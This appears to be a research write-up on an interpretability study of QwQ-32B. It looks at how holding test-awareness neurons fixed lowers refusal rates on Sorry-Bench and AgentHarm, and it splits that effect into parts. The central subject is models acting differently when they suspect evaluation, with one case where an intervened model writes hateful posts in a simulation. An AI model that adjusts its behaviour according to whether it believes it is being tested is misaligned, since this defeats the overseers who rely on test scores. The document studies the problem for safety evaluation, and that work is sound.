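Holding the selected neurons fixed in QwQ-32B also made it refuse less often. The simplest explanation is that the model normally writes "this may be a test", and this remark makes the rest of its output more cautious. If so, the intervention should have no effect in runs without such a remark.

Feng and colleagues checked this by running 440 requests from the safety benchmark Sorry-Bench three times each. They kept the 1,208 cases in which QwQ-32B did not mention a test, either in the unmodified run or in any run with selected neurons held fixed. In these cases, holding 30,000 selected neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the random neurons fixed lowered it to 54.5%. About 8 points of the 10-point drop were therefore specific to the selected neurons.

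The comparison with random neurons is slightly uneven, because 5% to 9% of the control runs did mention a test. Even if each mention raised the chance of refusal by 30 points, these runs would account for less than 3 of the 8 points. The judge could also have missed some mentions, because it read only the first 40,000 characters of the reasoning.

The result depends on how many neurons are held fixed. With only 1,000 fixed, the refusal rate in this set changed by 0.1 percentage points. On AgentHarm, fixing the same 1,000 made remarks about tests much rarer, while refusal stayed near its usual level. In QwQ-32B, an experimenter can therefore change the remarks largely independently of refusal, provided they change only the neurons most specific to the remarks.

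A conventional steering vector separated remarks about tests from refusals less well than holding 10,000 neurons fixed. On AgentHarm, the steering vector lowered refusals from 31.0% to 23.1%, but remarks about tests only from 14.0% to 11.0%. Holding the neurons fixed gave almost the same refusal rate, 22.3%, with remarks in just 1.5% of runs. This suggests that the remarks were not the main cause of the refusals, since refusal rates were similar even though one intervention reduced remarks much more.

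### Dividing the effect into three parts

The neurons could affect refusal in three ways. Holding them fixed removes the text about tests, and it may also weaken awareness that the model never puts into words. The neurons' output vectors may also point partly along the refusal direction, in which case the neurons influence refusal directly.

To measure the direct route, Feng and colleagues estimated a refusal direction at every layer by contrasting prompts that QwQ-32B nearly always refused with prompts it nearly always answered. They then repeated the intervention but kept each layer's output along that direction unchanged. For example, if holding the neurons fixed changes a layer's output by (−3, −2) and the refusal direction is (0, 1), the repeated intervention changes the output by (−3, 0).

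One AgentHarm task asked for hateful posts about refugees. The unmodified model's reasoning mentioned that the request might be a test, and the model refused. With 30,000 neurons held fixed, it wrote the posts in the simulated environment. With the refusal component preserved, it refused again, citing guidelines without mentioning a test.

With 10,000 neurons, the refusal rate across all 1,320 Sorry-Bench runs was 59.7% without intervention, 54.0% with the plain version and 57.3% with the preserving version. The plain version therefore lowered the rate by 5.7 points. The direct effect on the refusal direction accounts for 3.3 of these, the difference between the two versions. The researchers divided the other 2.4 points according to whether the unmodified run had mentioned a test. The table gives each part as a share of the total fall, with 95% intervals in brackets.

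| Neurons held fixed | Fall in refusal (points) | Awareness text | Other internal changes | Writing to the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

The text's share is small partly because the unmodified model mentioned a test in only 108 of the 1,320 runs. But even in those runs, removing the remark seems to have added little to the drop in refusal. With 10,000 neurons, the figures imply that the preserving version lowered refusal by about 3 points in those runs and by about 2 points in the rest. In Kimi K2.5, by contrast, Goodfire and UK AISI found that the remark itself changed compliance, so the role of the text probably varies between models.

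### Limits of the decomposition

The three shares come from one model and one benchmark. The researchers also used OLMo 3, but only to study remarks about tests and the neurons behind those remarks.

The middle share is an upper limit on the contribution of unverbalised awareness, because it includes every internal change that the other two shares leave out, such as a weaker sense that the request is harmful. Intervening on 30,000 neurons did lower a probe's score for awareness by 1.98 units before QwQ-32B had written anything. But intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of that drop could be general disturbance.

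The share for the refusal direction depends on how well that direction captures refusal. If the prompts that QwQ-32B refused also looked more like tests, the direction also captures some awareness of being tested, and the refusal share is too high. If refusal also uses other directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found in other models, some direct effects are counted in the middle share, and the refusal share is too low. When Feng and colleagues used a single direction from layer 44 instead, they got shares of 35% and 55%.

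They conclude that the same neurons carry awareness and refusal, but the evidence is stronger for the set than for individual neurons. Only 111 of the 30,000 neurons had output vectors strongly aligned with the refusal direction, about four times as many as in random sets. One highly ranked neuron mainly promotes words such as "refuse" and "avoid", while others promote "test". The set may therefore contain some neurons for suspicion and others for refusal that tend to be active in the same sentences. The researchers acknowledge that their method may select neurons with several functions or ones that respond to low-level features.

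### Why the other four variables remain open

The judge's instructions for finding suspicion sentences had separate labels for "test" and "fiction", and the researchers used only the "test" label. A sentence such as "this is a simulated scenario" therefore counted as ordinary reasoning. Any neurons that respond equally to tests and to fiction would look less distinctive in this comparison and rank lower. A run could also count as free of awareness even though the model had called the scenario fake. The experiment was not designed to show how fictionality relates to refusal.

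The judge also ignored comments on ethics and guesses about the user's purpose, unless the model concluded that the purpose was to test it. The labels didn't cover plausibility or the size of the possible harm. We can't assume that the shares for evaluation apply to these variables, or even that the effects have the same direction. For example, the neurons for test awareness in QwQ-32B support refusal, but neurons for "this is only a story" might oppose it.

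An experimenter could apply the same method to each variable by marking the sentences in which a model reasons that the forged reference is for a novel, that no hospital exists on the Moon, that a patient could die, or that the user wants to cheat. Each set of sentences would give its own ranking of neurons, which the experimenter could compare with random sets as before.

The overlap between the rankings would also help test whether the five variables reduce to one. Two random sets of 5,000 neurons from QwQ-32B's 1,769,472 would share about 14 (5,000 × 5,000 / 1,769,472). Sharing hundreds would suggest a shared mechanism, although the experimenter would have to allow for both sets coming mostly from the same layers, which would raise the overlap expected by chance.

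The reply-inversion task could be adapted too. After a request for the forged letter, the model could be asked whether the text is meant for a story, in one version where "yes" means fiction and another where "no" does. Steering along a fictionality direction should change the answers, while steering along the refusal direction should not. To test stakes, the question could be whether anyone would be badly hurt if the letter worked.

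### When refusal should depend on the facts

It would not always be a defect if refusal depended on one of these variables. A model that refused equally often whatever the user's purpose would treat the recruiter's trainer and the cheat alike. Joad and colleagues describe a central aim of training as aligning models with values such as helpfulness and harmlessness "while preserving sensitivity to user intent". It would be a problem if refusal did not depend on intent, and the same is true of stakes.

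| Variable | Refusal may properly depend on it when | Dependence is a fault when |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The user admits to planning a fraud | One alarming word outweighs a clearly harmless purpose |
| Stakes | The letter could put patients in danger | The model reacts to the word "emergency" in a trivial request |
| Fictionality | The letter would deceive only readers who don't know it is fiction, and all of them know | The story contains a method that works outside it |
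| Plausibility | No such hospital exists to receive the letter | The situation is strange but real |
| Evaluation | The test environment makes a harmful action harmless, and the model has good evidence of this | The model would answer the same request differently in ordinary use |

Of these variables, developers would least like refusal to depend on whether the model thinks it is being evaluated. A model that complies because a sandbox has no victims may be reasoning sensibly, but its test score no longer predicts what it will do for a customer.

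This affects what an evaluator should preserve when suppressing a model's awareness of being tested. Feng and colleagues suggest that such interventions could help correct safety scores, provided the evaluator preserves the refusal component. They are right if the neurons' effect on the refusal direction is part of how QwQ-32B responds to harmful requests in general. But suspicion of a test could also make the model refuse through this same effect. Preserving it would then keep refusals that would not occur in ordinary use, and the corrected score would still be too high.

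The fall in refusals in runs without remarks is consistent with either explanation. Holding a neuron at its average removes the variation in its activation between requests, and some of that variation was evidently supporting refusals. It might have reflected unspoken suspicion or the harmfulness of the requests. An experimenter could find out which by measuring the same neurons on equally harmful requests that differ in how much they look like tests. The evaluator should remove the neurons' extra effect if they promote refusal more strongly when only the signs of a test increase, but leave it in place if they respond only to increases in harm.
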